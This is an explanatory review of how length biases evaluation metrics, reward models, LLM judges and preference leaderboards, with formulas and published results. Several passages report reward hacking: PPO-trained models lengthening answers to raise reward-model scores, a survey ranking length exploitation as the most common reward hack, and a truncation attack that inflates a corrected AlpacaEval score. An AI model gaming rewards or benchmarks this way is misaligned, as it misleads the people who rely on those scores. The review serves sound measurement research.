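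Most datasets since then have had references of only one length, and writing more is expensive, so Shapira and colleagues tested whether one length would be enough. They used the DUC 2001 and 2002 summaries, for which NIST had collected references and human coverage scores at every target length. They scored every system summary with ROUGE recall, first against references of matching length and then against references of a single length, and checked how well each set of scores agreed with the human coverage scores.

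For ROUGE-1 in 2001, the average correlation was 0.86 with references of matching length, 0.87 with only the 50-word references, and 0.82 with only the 400-word ones. Short references did less well on ROUGE-2 in 2002, where the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.81 with 50-word references and to 0.76 with ten-word ones. Overall, a set of 50-word references was about as good as a full set.

Researchers can also use a common reference to plot a system's score against the length of its summaries and see where extra words add little to the score. One system from 2001 gained so little after 200 words that its 400-word summaries scored lower than its competitors' 200-word summaries.

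However, Shapira and colleagues calculated each correlation among summaries with the same target length, so their results, like Lin's, don't validate comparisons between summaries of different lengths. They used data from 24 systems built before neural summarization and called for similar tests on newer datasets. Their method requires systems that can write to a requested length, which many neural summarizers of the time could not do reliably.

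### A length penalty for content units

In 2022, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* introduced the RoSE benchmark, which returned to counting facts by hand. Its procedure resembles the pyramid method but uses one reference and gives every fact the same weight. The researchers split each reference into short "atomic content units", and annotators marked which ones a system's summary contained. For example, they split a reference about a football match into nine units, such as "Oscar is Brazilian". A summary by the BRIO system contained seven, for a score of 0.78, and one by the language model GPT-3 contained three.

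This score is a form of recall, so it rises with length. The benchmark therefore has a second, normalized version:

normalized score = score × exp(min(0, (1 − s/r) / α))

Here s is the length of the summary, r is the length of the reference, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Summaries no longer than the reference keep their full score. The researchers tried different values of α and chose 2, which brought the correlation between score and length close to zero. With α = 2, a summary twice as long as the reference keeps 61% of its score.

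All twelve systems tested on CNN/Daily Mail wrote longer summaries than the references on average, so the penalty affected all of their scores. Normalization lowered GSum's score from 44.5 to 34.9, while GLOBAL, which had nearly the same F1 but much shorter summaries, fell from 36.4 to 34.1. GLOBAL, whose summaries were the shortest of all, rose from last place to fifth, and BRIO rose from third to first.

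The method for choosing α assumes that scores should not correlate with length. If systems that write more also tend to choose better content, a penalty that removes the correlation also removes some of the credit they earned. The right α could also change whenever someone adds a system. The researchers used the score without the penalty by default. They argued that evaluators should report length openly as a separate aspect of quality, since some users want short summaries and others want informative ones.

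RoSE also provides stronger evidence about human preferences than the pilot by Sun and colleagues. Annotators rated the twelve systems' summaries of 100 articles, once without seeing the article and once with it. The systems' average ratings correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.88, and the two sets of ratings correlated with each other at 0.93, which suggests that reading the article did little to change which systems people preferred. When annotators instead compared the summaries with a reference, the correlation with length was −0.55. The same people could therefore appear to favour long or short summaries, depending on what they were asked to compare.

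Length does not explain every such preference. In a smaller comparison, summaries by GPT-3 and by BART, an earlier neural network, both averaged 69.5 words. Annotators who had read the article rated GPT-3's summaries higher, although these contained fewer of the content units in the reference summaries.

### Adjusting fourteen metrics

By the 2020s researchers had many alternatives to ROUGE. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, examined 14 automatic metrics, using three neural networks' summaries of news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. When they compared summaries whose source texts and references were of similar length, most metrics gave higher scores to longer summaries.

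To find out whether the longer summaries were better, the researchers shuffled the summaries so that each was scored against the reference for an unrelated article. Any remaining link between length and score could not come from how well a summary covered its own article. On the news data, moving a summary up by ten percentiles in length raised ROUGE-1 by 0.72 points before shuffling and by 0.46 points after it, so a large part of the gain required no relevant content. The same increase in length raised BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, by 0.27 points before shuffling but lowered it by 0.42 points after it.

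Guo and Vosoughi then tried to remove the effect. They trained a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another, to predict a metric's score from the summarizer and the lengths of the article, reference and summary. For each summary they made two predictions, one at its actual length and one at the length of the reference, and used the difference to adjust the score:

adjusted score = score × (1 − α × (p − q) / p)

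Here p is the score predicted at the summary's actual length, q is the score predicted at the reference's length, and α is the fraction of the difference p − q to remove. If a summary scores 0.40, with p = 0.40 and q = 0.36, the corrected score is 0.36 when α = 1 and 0.39 when α = 0.25.

They tested the adjusted metrics on 14 summarizers whose output people had rated for coherence. Setting α to one quarter raised the agreement between the metrics' rankings and the human ranking (Kendall's τ) by 0.10 on average. The table gives the unadjusted figures and the results of three corrections, including the one by Sun and colleagues. The averages are calculated from the published figures for each metric.

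| Agreement with people (Kendall's τ) | No adjustment | Random-summary normalization | Linear regression | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 metrics | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| METEOR | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| chrF | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The adjustment's effect varied widely between metrics. METEOR and chrF, two metrics from machine translation, accounted for about 40% of the Bayesian network's total gain. ROUGE-1, the metric whose length problem had started the discussion, agreed less well with human judgments after the adjustment.

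These figures are also less certain than they look. Fourteen summarizers form 91 pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes τ by about 0.02, so the average gain amounts to roughly five pairs. Guo and Vosoughi chose the best of nine values of α using the same human ratings on which they reported the improvement, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Coherence is also a questionable standard for these metrics, because it concerns how well the parts of a summary fit together, while most of the metrics measure the summary's similarity to a reference. A correction could improve agreement with coherence ratings and still make a metric worse at measuring content.

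### Metrics that penalize longer translations

The corrections for ROUGE all assume that longer texts receive too much credit. Some machine translation metrics have the opposite bias. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied quality estimation, in which a program rates a translation against the source text, without a reference translation. Some of these programs are neural networks trained on human ratings, and others are LLM judges that list the errors they find.

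Zhang and colleagues took professional translations that they considered free of errors and joined up to five consecutive passages from the same document. Adding correct text should not have changed the rating, but all six metrics rated five passages lower than one in all ten languages tested. On a 100-point scale, the trained metric MetricX-24 deducted 4 to 8 points, the equivalent of one or two minor errors, and an LLM judge based on Qwen3-8B deducted 5.4 to 13.5.

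They traced MetricX-24's penalty to its training data, in which long, error-free translations were rare, so the metric had learned to associate length with mistakes. Making the metric larger did not reliably reduce its preference for shorter translations, but training it to predict errors per unit of length made the penalty considerably smaller.

A second experiment used the same source text and varied only the wording of the translation. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations, one longer than the other, that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. A metric with no length bias would score the shorter translation higher half the time.

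| Metric | Preferred the shorter, from English | Preferred the shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| LLM judge, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| LLM judge, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The two trained metrics tended to score shorter translations higher, Llama and Qwen were nearly neutral, and Gemini scored longer ones higher. Subtracting credit for length would therefore help with ROUGE but worsen MetricX-24's bias. Qwen strongly penalized additional correct passages, but wordier phrasing of the same content barely changed its scores. So even for a single metric, the right adjustment depends on whether the longer text adds content or only words.

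## How length entered training from human preferences, 2020–2023

The translation metric MetricX-24 learned from human ratings to associate length with mistakes. Reward models also learn from human judgments, but developers use their scores to train other models as well as evaluate them. A length bias in a reward model can therefore change how much the trained model writes. OpenAI's researchers ran into this problem in 2020, when they first applied this kind of training to summarization on a large scale.

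### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a procedure now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They started with a "supervised" model, a language model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and then took three steps.

1. People compared pairs of summaries of the same text and chose the better one.
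2. A reward model learned to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.
3. The supervised model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the writing model to raise its scores.

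The quantity that PPO maximizes also includes a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the source text and y is the summary. The trained model assigns the summary probability π, the supervised model assigns it π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

If people choose the longer summary slightly more often than the shorter one, the reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. PPO can then raise the score by making summaries longer, and in Stiennon and colleagues' case it had a million attempts in which to do so. The drift penalty limits this effect. When *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) removed the penalty in a similar experiment, average output length rose from 51 to 220, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, fell from 58% to 42%.

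### A limit of 48 tokens

Stiennon and colleagues worked with Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 123,169 posts. The task was to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. The researchers wanted to reduce the effect of length on quality and to ensure that the lengths of human and automatic summaries overlapped enough for a controlled comparison.

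Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the work and found that summaries from OpenAI's released model always stayed under the limit. They suspect that the training code generated 48 tokens every time, discarded everything after the end-of-summary marker, and gave a score of −1 to any summary without that marker. If so, training penalized the model for not finishing within 48 tokens, whereas DUC only cut off the excess text.

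The limit affected the reference summaries and the model's summaries differently. Reddit users wrote the reference summaries without knowing about the limit, which the researchers applied afterwards by discarding posts. The trained model could learn to use the length allowed. Stiennon and colleagues report that its summaries tended towards the upper end of the range because the people comparing them preferred longer summaries within the limit. The summaries in the comparisons used to train the reward model also varied in length. Huang and colleagues found some of up to 169 tokens, with a median of 32 for the preferred summaries and 30 for the rejected ones.

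When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger models on news articles without further training, the summaries averaged 127 characters before training on human feedback and 175 after it, an increase of 38%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which trained a different language model on the Reddit data, reports an increase of 22%, from 132 characters to 161.

### Estimating the preference at equal length

People preferred the larger trained model's Reddit summaries to the references about 70% of the time. To estimate what the figure would have been at equal length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. Its inputs were the identities of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths, so it can be written as

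P(A preferred to B) = σ(a_A − a_B + γ × log(length of A / length of B))

The values a_A and a_B represent the systems' quality, and γ represents the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the corrected preference, σ(a_A − a_B). For example, if γ is 1 and A's summaries are 25% longer than B's, the length term is log 1.25, or about 0.22, and removing it lowers a preference of 70% to 65%.

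These values of γ and the length ratio are invented, but the actual correction had a similar effect, lowering the preference for the trained model by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and the supervised model of the same size. The trained model also outperformed the supervised model at every summary length, so the evidence for its advantage does not come from the regression alone.

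This is an early example of the post hoc length correction that Dubois and colleagues later applied to chat models. It assumes that a given proportional increase in length has the same effect for every system, but Stiennon and colleagues' own results on news articles cast doubt on that. An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale for the reference summaries, but 1.28 points for the smaller trained model, whose summaries were about half as long.

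Like the length penalty in RoSE, the correction removes credit for anything useful in the extra words, and human feedback had improved coverage of the post more than accuracy or coherence. Stiennon and colleagues call length a "confounding factor", but in the terms used above it is largely a mediator. The 70% is how often people preferred the model's summaries to the Reddit users', while the 65% estimates how often they would have done so if the model's summaries had been no longer.

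In other comparisons, length mattered more. People rated the first three sentences of a news article at 6.23 and the reference summary at 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. A regression estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which removes about four-fifths of their lead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a similar correction lowered the trained summarizer's win rate against its supervised model from 73% to 61%. For helpful chat answers, the win rate fell only from 64% to 61%. The paper calls the method imperfect because it depends on the regression capturing the effect of length accurately, and suggests that training all the models to write summaries of similar length would be more principled.

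### Length bias in the reward model

To test the larger reward model, Stiennon and colleagues also had people improve existing summaries with small edits. They then measured how often the reward model scored the edited version higher than the original, and how often a separate group of people preferred it. Both rates were about 89% when the edit made the summary longer. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the main text and an appendix give different figures), which suggests that the model undervalued good cuts.

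When both summaries came from a single supervised model, people also preferred the longer one in 56.9% of pairs, and the reward model scored it higher in 60.3%. The reward model had slightly exaggerated a tendency already present in the human choices. It could also reward plain repetition. When a post's title was used as the summary, the reward model scored two copies of the title higher than one about 42% of the time.

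### Longer chat answers

Chat models' answers had more room to get longer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of tools for studying this kind of training, PPO raised the average answer length from 278 to 637 characters. (The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but the models could write at most 300 tokens.) Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the average to 570 characters.

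A length limit on ChatGPT alone helped the small PPO model outscore it with human judges, who preferred the PPO model to a common baseline in 55% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 53%. The researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters, and both the human and the simulated judges preferred longer answers. Without the limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons in a later test with slightly different simulated judges, against 44% for the PPO model. The original simulated judges had preferred ChatGPT in 61% of comparisons even with the limit, so part of its later lead probably came from its ability rather than the length of its answers.

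Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from PPO came from length. They trained Llama-7B models on three datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, with users' upvotes as the measure of preference.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat answers. A language model wrote the better and worse answers on instruction, so nobody had to compare them.

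The researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each group. A rise within a group cannot come from a shift to much longer answers, so they attributed only the rest of the total gain to length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
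| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain came from longer answers, though this estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length groups. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, longer answers accounted for 85% of the gain. On Stack, the answers were already close to the maximum length, so lengthening them could add less.

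These shares concern the reward model's scores, not the quality of the answers. They also depend on the training goal. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained to recognize harmless answers tended to favour shorter ones. PPO with that model did not lengthen the output.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

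reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of that length scores 1, and one of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. The formula does not measure whether an answer is correct or relevant, though the drift penalty still kept the model close to its original writing style.

The next table gives average lengths in tokens and win rates against the model before PPO, as judged by a pool of simulated annotators from AlpacaFarm.

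| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with length only | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length only, no drift penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as rewarding predicted human preferences. On Stack, this may be because the simulated judges also favoured long answers, since picking the longest of eight answers won 57% of the time. That explanation does not fit WebGPT or RLCD, where the longest of eight answers were longer than those from length-only training but won far less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Training for length can therefore change content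 too, and a win rate does not separate the effect of length from that of content.

### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues applied some of their remedies to PPO. They tripled the drift penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a penalty for length, or left long answers out of training. They applied others to the comparisons used to train the reward model. "Balancing" discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. "Random pairs" added examples in which an answer to the question beat an answer to a different question. They also tried training only on the half of the data that an earlier reward model had found hard.

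Win rates in the following table are against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger drift penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
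| Balancing | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Random pairs | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Hard examples only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No method worked on all three datasets. In the runs marked "failed", the reward did not rise during training. The best results show that much of the extra length was unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut answers from 230 to 128 tokens with almost no loss in win rate, and balancing on Stack produced answers that were shorter than before PPO and won more often.

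Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet the WebGPT reward model, trained on the data that favoured length least, had the strongest correlation between length and reward (0.72). It matched the preference in only 61.5% of pairs, not far above the length rule. The reward models learned little from most comparisons, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

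Balancing did not reliably solve this problem. On WebGPT it removed the correlation but reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Dropping the separate reward model did not avoid the problem either. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on the comparisons, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

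### Early tests of LLM judges

By 2023 researchers were also using LLM judges in place of people, both to evaluate models and to produce comparisons for training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether padding could mislead these judges. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new version before the original. A list of five items became a list of ten making the same five points. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

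Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two. All three had correctly declared a tie between identical answers. The test is small and covers one obvious kind of padding, so GPT-4's good result does not show that it was neutral about length in general.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored longer answers more than people did. They first generated 100 answers to each of three creative writing prompts, such as a request for a blog post about Hawaii, and had GPT-4 compare them in pairs. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. Since the longer answers might have been better, they also compared both models' judgments with people's on a set of chat conversations. The models often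 agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. On a scale where 0 means that agreement does not depend on length, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

Stronger judges could also favor longer answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), language models debated with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and were told to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count. According to the paper, this made it hard to tell whether a new prompt had improved the arguments or only lengthened them.

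### Reward models in 2026

The results from 2023 do not apply to every current reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one older model and four newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark. For each question in a set of school mathematics questions, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or wordy.

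The older model, based on DeBERTa, did little better than chance when the correct answer was concise but chose it at a high rate when it was wordy. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for long answers. A reward model that penalizes wordiness enough to prefer a wrong answer can train a language model to give wrong answers, even though a reader might reasonably want a short solution to a school problem.

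Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still tended to give longer answers higher rewards across the varied prompts of RewardBench2, so the newer models do not simply favour short answers. The rank correlation between reward and length was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. Some of that correlation may exist because the longer answers were better. The mathematics test avoids this problem by holding correctness fixed, but it covers only one kind of question.

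Other work from 2026 also allows for length bias in either direction. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines it as a preference for either longer or shorter answers regardless of quality, and the LLM judges in *Judging the Judges* differed in which they preferred. The older pattern persists, however. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models raise their reward without doing the task better, still ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Developers therefore need to measure the direction of the bias in their own reward model before deciding whether to penalize length.

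## Length corrections in preference leaderboards, 2023–2026

Training on human preferences tended to make chat models' answers longer, and leaderboards based on LLM judges or public votes tended to reward the extra length. In 2024 AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, two of the best-known leaderboards, began to estimate how much of a model's score came from length and subtract it. Both used regression, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries.

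### How a prompt could change the ranking

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. Its designers randomized the order of the two answers shown to the judge, but they did not control for length or style because the people they had studied had preferences similar to the judge's. Developers later began using AlpacaEval as a public leaderboard. According to Dubois and colleagues, this showed that a model could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

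By early 2024 both the baseline and the judge were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. As described earlier, the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other models. With its ordinary prompt, Claude 2.1 had a win rate of 15.7%, behind Mixtral 8x7B at 18.3% and about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.8%. When told to answer in as much detail as possible, Claude 2.1 rose to 24.4%, well ahead of the other two models' ordinary results, so a developer could move up the leaderboard by adding one sentence to the prompt.

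### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers m to b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γₓ)

Here m is the evaluated model, b is the baseline, x is the instruction, and σ is the same function that turns a difference in reward into a probability. The sum in brackets has three parts.

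- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline.
- **Length:** d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model.
- **Instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison. The baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks, for example.

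Tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length adds less to the predicted preference. Dividing d by its standard deviation puts the differences on a common scale. The formula does not subtract the average difference, so zero still means the two answers are equally long.

To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average the resulting predictions over all 805 instructions:

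length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γₓ)

If a model answers an instruction in 2,400 characters and the baseline answers in 1,800, with a standard deviation of 600, the scaled difference is 1, and tanh(1) is about 0.76. Suppose the model term is −0.4, the instruction term is 0.1 and φ is 0.9 (all invented).

| | With the length term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
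| Model | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Length | 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.69 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0.39 | −0.30 |
| Predicted preference for the model | 60% | 43% |

The judge probably prefers this model's answer, but the regression attributes that preference to the answer's length and predicts that the model would lose if both answers were equally long. If the answer were 1,200 characters longer than the baseline's instead of 600, the prediction with the length term would rise only to 64%, because tanh has begun to level off.

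Dubois and colleagues chose this form partly to preserve two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and the win rates of two opponents still add up to 100%. With the fitted regression, they can also predict how any two models on the leaderboard would compare without running the judge again.

The method estimates the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models together, and then fits the other values separately for each model, so adding a new model does not change the published scores of the others. A leaderboard of 128 models needs 1,189 values in total, estimated from 103,040 judgments.

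It also estimates a separate length effect for each model. Stiennon and colleagues had used a single effect for every system, although their results on news articles suggested that it varied. But estimating the effect for one model requires the difference in length between its answers and the baseline's to vary across instructions. If a model always wrote almost exactly 600 characters more than the baseline, the length term would be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate it from the model term. The corrected score could then still include part of the advantage from length.

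### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction on the same six models and prompts. The next table gives each model's win rate with its ordinary prompt and the gap, in percentage points, between its lowest and highest win rates across the three prompts.

| Model | Win rate | Range | Length-controlled win rate | Length-controlled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0% | 41.4 | 50.0% | 9.7 |
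| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 10.9 | 23.7% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 15.8% | 13.8 | 30.2% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 15.2 | 25.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 5.4 | 19.3% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 0.9 | 5.9% | 2.3 |

The length correction reduced the normalized standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three prompts from about 25% to 10%. The improvement was less uniform in percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15 points to 12, and the ranges of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca grew slightly. The correction roughly doubled the weaker models' win rates, so the same range in points became smaller relative to the win rate.

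Some sensitivity to the prompt is also legitimate. A model told to be concise may leave out something useful, and Hu and colleagues found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. A correction that removed all variation between the three prompts would probably go too far.

The correction also reordered the March 2024 leaderboard. Most leading models gave shorter answers than the baseline, and many of them gained as a result.

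| Model | Length relative to baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.56 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.52 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 1.28 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.87 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

After the length correction, Snorkel's model went from leading Claude 3 Opus by six points to trailing it by ten. Proprietary models generally gained because they tended to write shorter answers, while the largest losses in rank were among open models trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the hypothesis that developers of open models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. However, preference training can lengthen answers even when developers aren't targeting a particular benchmark.

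A model's average length does not determine how much it gains. Claude 2 wrote slightly less than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but gained 11 points, while GPT-4 gained 14. Guanaco lost half a point even though its answers were shorter than the baseline's on average. That loss moved it down twelve places because the models near the bottom of the table had very similar scores.

Dubois and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. The win rates changed, but both ranked the same five models in the same order as the original judge had. The correction therefore did not depend entirely on one judge, though five models of very different strength are easy to rank.

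### Balancing or dividing the win rate

Other people had already proposed simpler corrections for AlpacaEval. One of these, the length-balanced win rate, is the unweighted average of the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on those where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes the shorter answer on 105 and wins 30%. Its ordinary win rate is 56%, but its length-balanced win rate is 45%.

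The length-normalized win rate instead divides the ordinary win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results with a scaled logistic curve. The result is no longer a true win rate, because the two models' scores may not add up to 100%. For example, if the formula divides the score of a model with longer answers by 1.2 and its opponent's by 0.8, win rates of 80% and 20% become 67% and 25%.

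| | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Variation across prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by truncation | 0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The length-controlled win rate did best on the first two measures, but simple division came surprisingly close and was harder to manipulate by truncating answers.

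### Truncating the weak answers

The last row of the table comes from a deliberate attack. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. This mostly useless output had an ordinary win rate of 3.7%, but a win rate of 25.9% under an early version of the length correction.

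The attack works because the truncated answers are very short and always lose, while the intact answers match the baseline's length and always win. A regression can fit this pattern by giving length a very strong effect. It then predicts that, at equal length, the truncated answers would have done about as well as the intact ones.

To limit the damage, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty for large values of φ (regularization). The regression then attributes poor results to the model first and uses length only to explain what remains. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on ordinary models. The manipulated score was still 8.5 points above the 3.7% win rate that the output had earned.

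Length balancing is far more vulnerable because it gives a small group of answers as much weight as a large one. Suppose an attacker leaves ten winning answers intact, each slightly longer than the baseline's, and truncates the other 795, all of which lose. The ordinary win rate is about 1%, but the length-balanced win rate is 50%, the average of 100% for the ten longer answers and 0% for the rest. Division by a length factor is safer because it only multiplies a win rate already close to zero.

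NIST's 2002 brevity bonus had a related weakness, since under its published formula an empty file could outscore a full summary. The attack on AlpacaEval was less rewarding in practice. Every version of GPT-4 in the published results had a length-controlled win rate of at least 30% with its answers intact, so truncating them would have lowered its score, even without regularization. The experiment still shows that nearly worthless text can get a high corrected score.

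Even without manipulation, the correction makes an assumption about what users want by comparing models as if their answers had the same length, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A model that gives an equally good answer in half the words gets no credit for saving the reader time. Like the one by Stiennon and colleagues, the correction can also remove credit for useful content in the extra words. The corrected win rate is a prediction, since no judge has read answers that the models wrote at equal length.

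### Agreement with a ranking that also favours length

The main evidence for the correction is that it brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest Dubois and colleagues knew of for any automatic benchmark. But the uncorrected ranking was already close, and the improvement fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.07), as did the advantage over MT-Bench (p = 0.06).

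It is also unclear how good a standard Chatbot Arena was. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and warn that its users may focus on superficial features. The Arena ranking they used in early 2024 did not correct for length. That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that longer answers tended to win more Arena votes, and that length mattered more than any of the formatting features it measured.

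Human judges can undervalue short answers in other settings too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji collected ratings of deliberately flawed answers from crowd workers, experts and language models. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short. A ranking based on such judgments would favour a model that wrote long answers, even if they contained some errors.

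Corrected scores can have a correlation of 0.98 with a length-biased ranking and still be biased by length. If Arena's voters reward length to some extent, the benchmark that best predicts their ranking would reward it to the same extent. AlpacaEval's judge probably overvalued length compared with the voters, so removing its preference for length brought the two rankings closer together. A partial correction might have agreed with Arena even better, so choosing between corrections by their correlation with Arena could favour one that leaves some length bias in place.

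The test on verbosity prompts avoids this problem because it compares each model only with itself. It is better evidence that the correction reduces the effect of length, but it cannot show how large the reduction should be.

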